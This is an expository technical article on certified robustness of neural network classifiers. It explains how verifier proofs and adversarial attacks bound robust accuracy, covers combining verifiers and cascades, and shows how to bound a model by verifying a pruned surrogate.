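# Certified accuracy of neural networks: how per-example verification results combine, and how the total compares with accuracy under attack

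## What a clean test, an attack and a verifier each say about one input

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a neural network classifier gets right and for which a program, the verifier, has proved that no change to the input within a stated limit alters the answer. Researchers use it to measure how well a classifier withstands small changes, because networks that do well on ordinary test data can fail on inputs that differ from that data by amounts a person would hardly notice. An input altered on purpose to cause such a failure is called an adversarial example. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) gives the example of a stop sign that an autonomous vehicle can miss after light vandalism.

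A figure for a whole test set is a count of results on single inputs, so the single input comes first.

### Scores, margins and the perturbation ball

A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns one score per class. It predicts the class with the highest score. A network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, takes 784 pixels and returns ten scores. It computes these scores in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds constants, and then applies an activation function, most often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Without activation functions, the whole network would be one linear function, and its robustness would be easy to determine.

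The allowed changes form the perturbation ball, the set of all inputs within a distance ε of the original. The distance depends on the norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it is the largest change to any one coordinate, so with ε = 0.1 and pixel values between 0 and 1, every pixel may independently shift up or down by as much as 0.1. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the straight-line distance. A result for one ball covers only that ball, so it gives no guarantee about rotated images or a different norm. Albarghouthi, among others, thinks that choosing the right property is harder than verifying it.

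The margin m(x) is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive when the classifier is right. The worst-case margin is the smallest value it takes anywhere in the ball:

Φ(x) = min m(x + δ), over all changes δ of size at most ε.

The input is robust exactly when Φ is above zero. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, sets up the same problem as one minimisation for each wrong class, and Φ is the smallest of the results. The methods below all compute or bound the value of Φ, although only its sign matters for robustness.

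A network small enough to check by hand shows how they do this. It has one input x and two classes. The true class always scores 1, and the other class scores ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the margin is

m(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The test input is x = 0 and the radius is 0.8, so x may lie anywhere from −0.8 to 0.8. A person can see that the two ReLU terms add up to the absolute value of x, so the margin falls from 1 in the middle to 0.2 at either end. Φ is therefore 0.2, and the input is robust. A general-purpose program doesn't have this simplification and must work through the weights and ReLUs one at a time.

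### What a clean test and an attack can return

A clean test runs the network once, on the unperturbed input. A wrong answer shows that the network is not robust there, because the ball includes that input. If the answer is right, the network could still be wrong elsewhere in the ball. In the example, m(0) = 1, which means only that Φ is at most 1.

The margin at any other point in the ball is also an upper bound on Φ. An attack searches for a point where the margin is below zero. If it finds one, that point is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the network. If it finds none, the sign of Φ remains unknown.

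Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack. It uses a loss, a quantity that rises as the network comes closer to a mistake. At each step, the attack computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest, moves the input a little that way, and, if the input has left the ball, returns it to the nearest point in the ball. The attack often takes a hundred steps or more, and many evaluations restart it from several random points.

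Whether a PGD search finds a counterexample can depend on where it starts. If the radius in the small example were 1.2 instead of 0.8, Φ would be −0.2, and every allowed x above 1 or below −1 would be a counterexample. Common software assigns ReLU a slope of 0 at z = 0, so a search that starts at x = 0 has a zero gradient and never moves. A search that starts at x = 0.1 moves to 1.2 and finds a counterexample.

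On real networks, the attack can fail for less obvious reasons. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some failures to the fixed step size and others to the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks to nothing when the network puts almost all its probability on the true class. On one published model for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, nearly every coordinate of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved little. Dividing all the scores by a constant made the attack work again, even though this doesn't change any of the classifier's answers.

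Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, the gradient-based attack FAB, and Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs. They applied it to more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They recommend it as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack.

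That caution seems right to me, in logic as well as from experience, because even a long search checks only a tiny fraction of the ball.

 

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an image of an eight that PGD failed to make the network misclassify at ε = 0.1, using 200 steps from each of ten random starts. Exhaustive search then found a perturbation of the same size that made the network classify the image as a two.

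### What a verifier can return

A verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound L on Φ, and many verifiers also keep an upper bound U, for instance from the best point an attack has found. Under the rule given in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the input is proved robust if L is above zero, robustness is refuted if U is below zero, and the input is undecided if zero lies between them. The annual competition for verifiers uses the same outcomes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists a proven property, a counterexample, and the remaining timeouts, errors and "unknown" results, which earn no points.

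A verifier is sound if it never declares a non-robust input robust, and complete if it can decide whether any input is robust, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "undecided" would be sound. When a sound but incomplete verifier fails to prove an input robust, either a counterexample exists or the bound was too loose, and the failure does not show which.

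**Interval bound propagation** is the simplest way to get L. It replaces each value passing through the network with a range. Gowal and colleagues describe each range by its centre μ and half-width r. A layer with weights W and constants b gives a new centre Wμ + b and a new half-width |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. ReLU then acts on the two ends of each range. The method takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

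In the example both x and −x range from −0.8 to 0.8, so each ReLU ranges from 0 to 0.8. Subtracting both from 1 gives a margin between −0.6 and 1. The proof fails because this lower bound is negative, although the true minimum is 0.2. The bound allows for both ReLUs reaching 0.8 together, which would need x to be 0.8 and −0.8 at once. Intervals can be exact when no quantity enters the calculation twice. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) use the toy network 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) in *CTBENCH*, with both inputs between −1 and 1. Intervals give its true output range, 0 to 2.

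**Linear relaxation** keeps track of the connection that intervals lose. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a widely used version, CROWN. It encloses each activation function between two straight lines. For a ReLU whose input z ranges from a negative l to a positive u, the upper line runs through the two ends of the curve:

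ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The method starts at the output and substitutes these lines layer by layer, choosing the upper or lower line by the sign of the weight that multiplies it, until only a linear function of the input remains. A simple formula gives this function's minimum over the ball.

With l = −0.8 and u = 0.8, the upper line is 0.5z + 0.4, so ReLU(x) is at most 0.5x + 0.4 and ReLU(−x) is at most −0.5x + 0.4. Adding the two bounds cancels x and leaves 0.8. The margin is therefore at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which proves the input robust. This lower bound happens to equal Φ.

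The match is exact because the worst points of this network happen to lie at the ends of the range, where the line touches the ReLU. At z = 0 the line is 0.4 too high, and in a deep network such gaps feed into the next layer and can accumulate. The method's advantage is speed. Zhang and colleagues reported bounds for networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, at a time when an exact solver could need hours for 300 neurons.

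**Branch and bound** makes a loose bound useful by splitting the problem into parts. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) showed that several earlier exact methods were special cases of it. The program computes a lower bound for the whole ball. If that bound is not positive, it splits the ball and bounds each part. It discards every part whose bound is positive, splits the others again, and stops when it finds a counterexample or has no parts left.

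With plain intervals, the program's first lower bound on the margin in the example is −0.6, so it splits at x = 0. On the left half, ReLU(x) is always 0 and ReLU(−x) is at most 0.8, so the margin is at least 0.2. By symmetry, the same bound holds on the right half. Both bounds are positive, so the proof is complete after one split.

That split divided the range of the input, which works well when there are few inputs. Bunel and colleagues found it often inadequate for images and split on the ReLUs instead. As *Fast and Complete* (2020) explains, each such split creates one case in which the ReLU's input is negative and one in which it is not. The ReLU is linear in each case. Once every ReLU is fixed to one case, the network is linear on that piece and a linear program finds the exact minimum. Splitting thus makes an incomplete bounding method part of a complete verifier, as *Solving Probabilistic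 Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) points out for both intervals and CROWN. The winner of the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors.

### Why some inputs stay undecided

If the bounds leave k ReLUs open, splitting can produce 2ᵏ combinations of cases, which is about 10³⁰ for k = 100. On many inputs, good bounds rule out most of these combinations early, but no known method avoids exponential growth on all inputs.

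Complexity theory gives a reason to expect that none will. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, study the problem of deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on the input and output. Searching for a counterexample is one case of this problem. They prove the problem NP-complete, repairing gaps in an earlier proof by Katz and colleagues. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all.

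The proof of hardness encodes a logic problem, 3SAT, as a network. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition has the form "a or b or c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when at least one of the three is true and 0 when none is. The network adds these expressions over all the conditions, and further ReLUs restrict the inputs to 0 and 1. Finding an input for which the sum equals the number of conditions therefore solves the 3SAT problem.

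Sälzer and Lange also trace the difficulty to finding which linear piece of each ReLU is in use. Once those pieces are fixed, the rest is an ordinary linear program, solvable in polynomial time, so the whole problem becomes polynomial when the number of ReLUs is bounded. The problem is still NP-hard, however, for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves it NP-complete for networks only four neurons wide. The *SoK* survey by Li and colleagues cites a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee even a constant fraction of the radius that a complete one would certify.

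These statements are about the worst case, and many inputs are easy, but a verifier has to stop at some point on the others. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, then tried a linear relaxation, and counted the image as attackable if both failed. Mao and colleagues set a limit of 1,000 seconds per input. A complete verifier with a time limit can therefore leave inputs undecided, and some of those may be robust.

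### Three accuracies and their names

Counting over a test set gives three different figures, for a fixed network, norm and radius:

- Certified accuracy, C, is the share of test inputs for which a given verifier proves a correct and unchanging answer. Undecided inputs do not count towards it, so it depends on the verifier and its time limit.
- True robust accuracy, R, is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. It depends on no tool, and usually nobody knows it.
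- Empirical robust accuracy, E, is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after a given set of attacks.

With a sound verifier, C ≤ R ≤ E. All three are fractions of the full test set, including inputs that the network misclassifies without any perturbation.

Papers do not use these names consistently. Croce and Hein write "robust accuracy" for E. Mao and colleagues define "adversarial accuracy" as R, the share of inputs that are truly robust, but measure it with attacks, which yields E. The most confusing usage is in *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026), where "empirical robust accuracy" means the share of inputs that a verifier has certified.

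| Work | Term used there | Quantity here |
|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | robust accuracy | E |
| Gowal and colleagues | verified error rate | 1 − C |
| Mao and colleagues | certified accuracy | C |
| Mao and colleagues | adversarial accuracy | R as defined, E as measured |
| Maleki and Adibi | true robust accuracy | R |
| Maleki and Adibi | empirical robust accuracy, later "robust accuracy" | C |
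| Li and colleagues (2026) | CA, with a lower and an upper bound | R |

The "CA" in the last row must be the unknown share R, because it lies between two bounds, and C is a known number once a verifier has finished. C and R are equal when an exact verifier settles every input, which may be why the usage causes little trouble in that paper. The sign convention also varies. Maleki and Adibi subtract the true class's score from the other class's score, so their worst-case margin is negative for a robust input, while Φ is positive.

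## Proofs: how results on single inputs bound robust accuracy

Now that the three accuracies have names, C ≤ R ≤ E takes only a few lines to prove. Take a test set of N inputs with margin bounds L ≤ Φ ≤ U for each. A verifier supplies L. An attack supplies U, the smallest margin at any point it tried, the unperturbed input included. Then

C = (number of inputs with L > 0) / N,

R = (number of inputs with Φ > 0) / N,

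E = 1 − (number of inputs with U ≤ 0) / N.

Since L ≤ Φ ≤ U for each input, an input with L > 0 also has Φ > 0, and an input with Φ > 0 also has U > 0. So every input that counts towards C also counts towards R, and every input that counts towards R also counts towards E. Dividing the counts by N gives C ≤ R ≤ E.

The argument holds for any classifier, provided that L and U are true bounds. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) states the same two bounds as averages over the population that the data come from. Its summary gives the attack's success rate as the overestimate, but it has to be the failure rate. The count above includes only the N inputs of one test set, and extending it to the population adds sampling error, which a later section covers.

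Misclassified inputs need no separate rule, since U is below 0 for them before any attack is run. E therefore can never exceed clean accuracy. If an attack reaches a point where two classes have the same score, then U = 0 and the input is not robust under the definition used here. A tool that counts an attack as successful only when the margin is strictly negative will report a slightly higher E, which is still an upper bound on robust accuracy.

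### What the gap consists of

The difference E − C is the share of inputs with L ≤ 0 < U, which are the undecided ones. For each of them Φ is either above 0 or not, so the gap has two parts:

E − C = (R − C) + (E − R).

R − C is the share of inputs that are robust but that the verifier failed to prove robust, and it measures how loose the verifier is. Maleki and Adibi call these inputs false negatives. E − R is the share of inputs that are not robust but that the attack failed to break, and it measures how weak the attack is.

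The small network with margin 1 − |x| gives an example of each kind. At radius 0.8, plain intervals give L = −0.6 and a gradient search from x = 0 gives U = 1. At radius 1.2, L falls to −1.4 and U is still 1. Both cases are undecided, but the first belongs to R − C because Φ is 0.2, and the second belongs to E − R because Φ is −0.2.

A wide gap between C and E is therefore hard to interpret on its own. The network may be more robust than anyone can prove, or less robust than the attacks suggest. A better verifier can only raise C and a better attack can only lower E, and neither bound can pass R. If C and E are equal, R is known exactly. On small networks, an exact verifier can measure both parts of the gap, R − C and E − R, as a later section shows.

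Some inputs are left undecided because the verifier stops with an error before computing a bound. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, ran eight complete verifiers with default settings on 79 published image classifiers. On 2,500 problems from CIFAR-10 networks with ReLU activations, each of the five CPU-based verifiers stopped with an error about 1,400 times or more, mostly because of the network's structure. Such errors would lower C just as loose bounds do.

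### Conditions for comparing C with E

The proof compares counts over one list of inputs, so the verifier and the attack must use the same network, inputs and ball, and both totals must have the same denominator. The verifier must also be sound. A later section describes certificates that turned out to be wrong.

The denominator is easy to get wrong because some evaluations count all test inputs and others count only those the network classifies correctly. The 2022 verifier competition left out misclassified images, as König and colleagues note. Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly, a verifier proves 480 of them robust, and an attack breaks 250, leaving 550. Over all 1,000 images, certified accuracy C is 48% and empirical accuracy E is 55%. Over the 800 correct ones, the figures are 60% and about 69%. Someone who took the 60% from one paper and the 55% from another would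 find a certified accuracy above the empirical one, which is impossible for a sound verifier. Multiplying the figure for correctly classified inputs by the clean accuracy on the same test set corrects the mismatch, in this case giving 60% × 0.8 = 48%.

A proof for one ball also covers every ball inside it, because shrinking the ball cannot lower Φ. C at ε = 0.3 is therefore a valid, if pessimistic, lower bound on R at ε = 0.1, but C at 0.1 gives no lower bound on R at 0.3. The same applies across norms: the ℓ2 ball of radius ε lies inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, so an ℓ∞ proof covers both. For an ℓ2 proof to cover the ℓ∞ ball, its radius must be larger by a factor of the square root of the number of input dimensions. This factor is 28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, so an ℓ2 proof needs a radius of at least 2.8 to cover the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1.

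Limits on pixel values are a less obvious case. In *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh (2019) let perturbed pixels leave the valid range from 0 to 1, and note that enforcing the range on MNIST typically lowers the verified error by 1–2%. An attack that respects the range searches a smaller set than their verifier covers, so the inequality still holds but is slightly looser.

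A second, weaker measure counts pairs of an input and a wrong class. If a verifier proves an MNIST image safe against eight of the nine wrong classes, the image adds eight successes out of nine to this count but nothing to the certified accuracy C. The fraction of pairs proved safe is usually higher than C and can exceed the accuracy under attack, E.

### Joining results input by input

Several verifiers and several attacks can run on the same test set, and the bounds on robust accuracy depend heavily on how one combines their results. For example, in a test set of ten inputs, verifier A proves inputs 1 to 4 robust and verifier B proves inputs 3 to 6 robust. Attack P breaks inputs 9 and 10, and attack Q breaks inputs 8 and 10.

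| Input | Verifier A | Verifier B | Attack P | Attack Q | Joined result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | proved | – | – | – | robust |
| 3, 4 | proved | proved | – | – | robust |
| 5, 6 | – | proved | – | – | robust |
| 7 | – | – | – | – | undecided |
| 8 | – | – | – | broken | not robust |
| 9 | – | – | broken | – | not robust |
| 10 | – | – | broken | broken | not robust |

Each verifier alone gives C = 40% and each attack alone gives E = 80%, so the best total of each kind shows only that R is between 40% and 80%. The joined list has six proofs and three counterexamples, which narrows R to between 60% and 70%. Only input 7 has neither a proof nor a counterexample.

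The joined share depends on which inputs each verifier proves, so it cannot be calculated from published totals alone. If two verifiers each prove four of ten inputs, they may prove the same four or eight different ones, so the joined share could be anything from 40% to 80%. For margin bounds, joining means keeping the largest lower bound L and the smallest upper bound U for each input. The joined result is sound if every verifier is sound, but one faulty verifier can make it wrong.

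Results can also be combined class by class. On MNIST, L is the smallest of nine bounds, one for each wrong class, and these can come from different verifiers. Maleki and Adibi give the bounds for an image of an eight under two relaxations based on semidefinite programming (SDP). Such relaxations also track products of pairs of neuron values, which makes them tight but slow. The looser one ruled out eight of the nine wrong classes but fell short by 0.0355 on the class "two". The tighter one ruled out that class by a margin of 0.1793. Only that class needed the tighter relaxation, which took about 35 minutes per class on average.

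Running two verifiers takes more computing time than running one, so a fair comparison gives both options the same total. König and colleagues therefore gave each verifier in a pair half the usual hour. On the CIFAR-10 problems, Neurify alone solved 915 of 2,500 and VeriNet alone solved 841, while together they solved 963. On the MNIST problems, the best pair solved 1,817, compared with 1,799 for the better of the two alone. These gains are small, but they took no extra computing time. A problem counts as solved if a verifier finds either a proof or a counterexample. At least one of the five CPU-based verifiers solved 972 of the CIFAR-10 problems, but only 26 of those were solved by a proof, so the verifiers mostly lowered E there rather than raising C.

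The number of problems a verifier solves alone is also a poor guide to how much it adds to a group. On MNIST, Neurify solved 871 problems and VeriNet solved 1,799, but removing Neurify would have reduced the joint total more than removing any other verifier.

### Running verifiers in sequence

Maleki and Adibi join verifiers in a cascade. The cheapest one tries every input, and each later one receives only the inputs that nobody has proved yet. Their first theorem is the union rule from the ten-input example, with the consequence that the cascade certifies at least as many inputs as its best member. For two verifiers with average times T₁ and T₂ per input, of which the first proves n₁ inputs, the total time is

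N × T₁ + (N − n₁) × T₂.

The main example is an MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons, tested at ε = 0.25 under the ℓ∞ norm. Its developers had trained it with an SDP-based penalty. A fast verifier based on linear programming certified 14% of the inputs, and the SDP verifier certified 22%. The cascade certified 36%, and the average time per input fell from 156 to 72 minutes. The introduction gives 48% as the upper bound on R, but in the detailed results PGD succeeded on 58% of the inputs, which makes the upper bound 42%. R on this sample therefore lies between 36% and 42%.

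The 72-minute time is for a variant that also drops constraints with little effect on the bound. The plain cascade took 134 minutes, which is 86% of 156, as the formula predicts if the first verifier proves 14% of the inputs and takes almost no time. All the cascade times in the paper agree with the formula to about a hundredth of a minute, so Maleki and Adibi probably calculated them instead of timing the runs.

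The jump in certified accuracy is stranger. The linear verifier certified 14% of inputs, the SDP verifier 22%, and the two together 36%, so they had no proved input in common. Maleki and Adibi expected the SDP verifier, which is tighter, to prove everything the linear one could, and they attribute the discrepancy to its failure to converge on some inputs. That may be right, but the SDP verifier would have had to fail on every input that the linear one could prove, while succeeding on 22% that the linear one could not. The verifiers overlapped much more at smaller radii. At ε = 0.2 they certified 14% and 66% alone and 68% together, so they shared 12 of the 14 points, and at ε = 0.15 they shared all 14.

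The paper doesn't give the sample size, but it was probably small, because all the accuracies are even percentages, which would fit 50 images. If so, the 14 points the linear verifier contributed correspond to seven images. The union rule needs no experimental support, but this experiment is weak evidence of how much a cascade gains in general.

### How fragile the count is

C depends only on the sign of L. An input with L = 0.001 counts as much as one with L = 5, although a slight change to the network could invalidate the first proof. The curve C(t), the share of inputs with L above t, also reflects the size of L. It equals C at t = 0 and never rises as t grows.

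Suppose the joined bounds for inputs 1 to 6 in the table are 2.1, 1.4, 0.9, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.02. Then C(0) is 60%, C(0.1) is 40% and C(1) is 20%. A third of the certified inputs have bounds below 0.1. If a change to the network shifts every margin by at most t, at least a share C(t) of the inputs stays provably robust. Replacing the network with a surrogate whose scores differ by at most τ is one such change, with t = 2τ, as the next section shows. The earlier proof also holds for every threshold t, giving C(t) ≤ R(t) ≤ E(t), where R(t) and E(t) are the shares of inputs with Φ and U above t.

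Margins this thin do occur. For an image of an eight at ε = 0.2, the SDP verifier of Maleki and Adibi proved by a margin of only 0.00028 that the class "three" could not win. Such a proof is reliable only if the solver's numerical error is smaller than the margin.

The height of the curve, however, depends on the arbitrary scale of the network's scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes every margin and every bound ten times larger. The predictions, the counterexamples and C stay the same, but the curve changes, because the old value of C(0.1) is now at t = 1. A difference between two networks in C(1) may therefore reflect only the sizes of their scores.

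Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem in their work on ensembles, where they add up the scores of several networks with chosen weights. Their lower bound on a margin has the form

L = c − ε × s,

where c is a constant for the given input and wrong class, and s is the sensitivity, a measure of how strongly the bound reacts to changes in the input. Before combining the networks, they divide each network's bounds by its average c. What matters for robustness, they argue, is c relative to s and not the absolute margin. The ratio c/s is unaffected by rescaling, and it is a distance in input space.

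### From margins to distances

A Lipschitz constant turns this idea into a theorem. A network has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by a distance d moves the vector of scores by at most K × d, with both distances in the ℓ2 norm. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove that a perturbation δ cannot make the margin negative as long as

m(x) ≥ √2 × K × ‖δ‖.

The factor √2 arises because the margin against one wrong class is the difference of two scores. If the score vector moves by a distance D, this difference changes by at most √2 × D, which happens when one score falls by D/√2 and the other rises by the same amount. Since D is at most K × ‖δ‖, the margin changes by at most √2 × K × ‖δ‖. The same limit holds for every wrong class and hence for the smallest margin, so an input with margin m(x) is safe up to the distance m(x) / (√2 K). With m(x) = 3 and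 K = 10, that is about 0.21. Multiplying the scores by ten raises m(x) to 30 and K to 100, which does not change the distance.

This is enough to build a verifier, with L = m(x) − √2 K ε. Because K depends only on the network, the verifier computes it once and then needs just one run of the network and one division for each image.

The result holds for any upper bound on K, but in practice most of the method's looseness comes from that bound. Usually the bound is the product of the layers' constants. For the network with margin 1 − |x|, both layers of weights have constant √2 and ReLU has constant 1, so the product is 2 and the safe distance around x = 0 is 0.35. The true constant of the whole network is 1, which would give a safe distance of 0.71, while the actual distance to the nearest tie is 1. Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a second version of the theorem that treats each wrong class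 separately, using the difference between its last-layer weights and those of the correct class. In this example, it increases the safe distance from 0.35 to 0.5.

For an MNIST network with ordinary training, they also estimated how much smaller the certified distance was than the distance at which an attack succeeded. The computed constant was about 40 times the largest slope they could find. Using a separate constant for the neighbourhood of each input would have gained only a further factor of 1.13, and a factor of 1.82 still separated the result from the adversarial examples the attack found. Together, these factors made the certified distance roughly one eightieth of the attack distance. A low C from this method is therefore weak evidence about an ordinary network, which is one reason they also train networks to have small constants.

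The theorem also shows that C(t) is a lower bound on R at the larger radius ε + t / (√2 K). Suppose a verifier has found L above t for an ℓ2 ball of radius ε. Any point at a distance r outside the ball has a margin of at least L − √2 K r, so the input stays robust up to the larger radius.

Searching for the largest safe radius of each input is more direct but takes far more computation. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, call this radius the critical ε. They measure it because two networks with similar robust accuracy at a preset ε may differ greatly in how far beyond ε many of their inputs stay safe. For 12 MNIST networks, they tried radii from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, running two queries to a complete verifier at a time and narrowing the range after each answer. The search took about 12 queries and three and a half hours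 of processor time per image.

For each image, it returns the largest radius at which it proved robustness and the smallest at which it found a counterexample. The critical ε lies between these two radii, just as Φ lies between L and U. Time-outs and other failures widened this interval beyond one step for 61 of 2,301 images. The share of images whose critical ε reaches a given radius estimates R at that radius. These estimates cover all radii at once and do not depend on the size of the scores. Bosman and colleagues include only correctly classified images, so their shares must be multiplied by clean accuracy before they can be used in C ≤ R ≤ E.

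### When two models can be ranked

Suppose two models are evaluated on the same inputs with the same ball, and their robust accuracies R₁ and R₂ lie in the intervals [C₁, E₁] and [C₂, E₂]. If C₁ > E₂, model 1 is certainly more robust on these inputs, because R₁ ≥ C₁ > E₂ ≥ R₂. If the intervals overlap, they don't settle which model is more robust, even when model 1 has both the higher C and the higher E. For example, with intervals of 60% to 75% and 50% to 70%, R₁ could be 61% and R₂ could be 69%.

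Maleki and Adibi provide a real example. They tested the network with SDP-based training, which they call Grad-NN, and LP-NN, which has the same architecture but was trained against a linear relaxation. Their SDP results for the two networks are identical at every radius, including running times to the hundredth of a minute, which is hard to believe for networks trained separately. The table therefore uses the cascade for Grad-NN but only the linear verifier for LP-NN, and takes the upper bounds from PGD.

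| ε | Grad-NN, C to E | LP-NN, C to E | Order of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 88% to 90% | 82% to 88% | Grad-NN at least as robust |
| 0.15 | 84% to 84% | 80% to 88% | open |
| 0.20 | 68% to 72% | 78% to 84% | LP-NN more robust |
| 0.25 | 36% to 42% | 78% to 78% | LP-NN more robust |

The order changes with the radius, so "more robust" has no meaning here without an ε. Ranking networks by C from a single verifier can also be misleading. In the first row, at ε = 0.1, Grad-NN is at least as robust as LP-NN, yet the linear verifier alone certified 42% of the inputs for Grad-NN and 82% for LP-NN. The verifier was much tighter on LP-NN because that network's training had used the same kind of relaxation. These comparisons cover only the images in the sample. If there were only 50, the lead of 78% over 72% at ε = 0.2 is three images, which sampling error could easily explain.

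Results on single inputs don't help to separate two models in the way they help to join two verifiers. An input that is undecided for both models could turn out robust for either one alone, so the smallest possible value of R₁ − R₂ is C₁ − E₂ whichever inputs are involved. Rewriting C₁ > E₂ shows what would help:

R₁ − R₂ > (R₁ − C₁) + (E₂ − R₂).

The bounds prove that model 1 is more robust than model 2 only if the true difference in robust accuracy exceeds the verifier's looseness on model 1, R₁ − C₁, plus the attack's weakness on model 2, E₂ − R₂. The other two gaps, E₁ − R₁ and R₂ − C₂, don't affect the comparison, so a researcher with limited computing time should use it to verify the model that looks better and attack the one that looks worse.

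## Proofs: bounding a model by verifying a simpler copy

The bounds on R₁ − R₂ don't use any relationship between the two models. If one model is a slightly altered copy of the other, a proof about either also bounds the other's behavior. We can therefore bound a model that takes too much computation to verify by verifying a copy that is easier to verify. Pruning, which sets small weights to zero, is a common way to make such a copy. It narrows the ranges of values inside the network, which may leave a verifier fewer combinations of ReLU cases to search.

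Li and colleagues prove a result, valid for any verifier, that converts bounds on the pruned copy into bounds on the original. They want small networks because they run part of the search on Ising machines, hardware that handles a limited number of two-valued variables. Below, f is the original model and g is its pruned copy, the surrogate. The residual bound τ is the most that any score of f can differ from the same score of g anywhere in the perturbation ball.

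### Where the 2 comes from

At any point in the ball, the true class's scores in f and g differ by at most τ. The highest scores among the other classes also differ by at most τ, even if a different class ranks highest in each model. This is because no other class in f can score more than τ above the highest such score in g, and the class that ranks highest in g scores at most τ lower in f. The margin is the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, so it differs by at most 2τ between the two models. Li and colleagues call this property margin stability.

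Without further information, the factor of 2 cannot be reduced. Suppose g gives the true class a score of 1.0 and the next-highest class 0.8, and τ is 0.1. Then f may give both classes 0.9, which reduces the margin from 0.2 to 0. The Lipschitz bound of Tsuzuku and colleagues has √2 instead of 2 because it limits the changes in the two scores jointly, whereas here each score can change by the full τ.

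The step to worst-case margins compares the models at one point at a time. Let x* be the point in the ball where f has its smallest margin. The margin of g at x* is at least Φ_g, its own worst case, so

Φ_f = m_f(x*) ≥ m_g(x*) − 2τ ≥ Φ_g − 2τ.

The same argument at the worst point of g gives Φ_f ≤ Φ_g + 2τ. The two worst points need not coincide. A verifier that has found L_g ≤ Φ_g ≤ U_g for the surrogate has therefore also shown that

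L_g − 2τ ≤ Φ_f ≤ U_g + 2τ.

If L_g is above 2τ, f is robust at this input. If U_g is at or below −2τ, f is not robust there.

The proof also works with f and g exchanged. The exchanged version may matter more in practice, since developers usually deploy the pruned model and keep the original as a reference.

### Bounds for a whole test set

Counting over the N test inputs gives

(number of inputs with L_g > 2τ) / N ≤ R_f ≤ 1 − (number of inputs with U_g ≤ −2τ) / N.

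The left-hand side is the surrogate's curve C(t) at t = 2τ. With τ = 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary bounds for g. With τ > 0, the interval is wider by the share of inputs with 0 < L_g ≤ 2τ plus the share with −2τ < U_g ≤ 0. The verifier decided these inputs for g, but by margins too small to decide them for f.

Better verification of g can decide more inputs for f, but not necessarily all of them. Even a complete verifier, which finds Φ_g exactly for every input, leaves f undecided on inputs with Φ_g between −2τ and 2τ, so it is incomplete as a verifier for f.

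The scale of the scores made C(t) hard to compare between networks, but it is not a problem here because τ scales with the margins and their bounds.

### Computing τ layer by layer

The theorem is useful only if someone can find a valid τ without solving the original problem. Li and colleagues give a formula for a network of K layers:

τ = sum over layers k of (‖W′ₖ₊₁‖ × … × ‖W′_K‖) × ‖ΔWₖ‖ × Hₖ₋₁.

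W′ stands for the weights of the pruned network, and ΔWₖ for the weights that pruning removed from layer k. Hₖ₋₁ is an upper bound, over the whole ball, on the absolute values that enter layer k of the original network. The norm ‖W‖ is the largest sum of the absolute values of the weights entering any one neuron. It is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs, where the size of a difference is its largest coordinate in absolute value.

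The formula follows from tracking eₖ, the largest difference between the two networks after layer k. Some of this difference comes from earlier layers. The inputs to layer k already differ by up to eₖ₋₁, and the pruned layer magnifies that by at most ‖W′ₖ‖. The rest is new, because the two layers have different weights and would disagree by up to ‖ΔWₖ‖ × Hₖ₋₁ even on identical inputs. ReLU never increases a difference. Hence

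eₖ ≤ ‖W′ₖ‖ × eₖ₋₁ + ‖ΔWₖ‖ × Hₖ₋₁,

and e₀ = 0 because both networks receive the same image. Applying this inequality layer after layer produces the sum.

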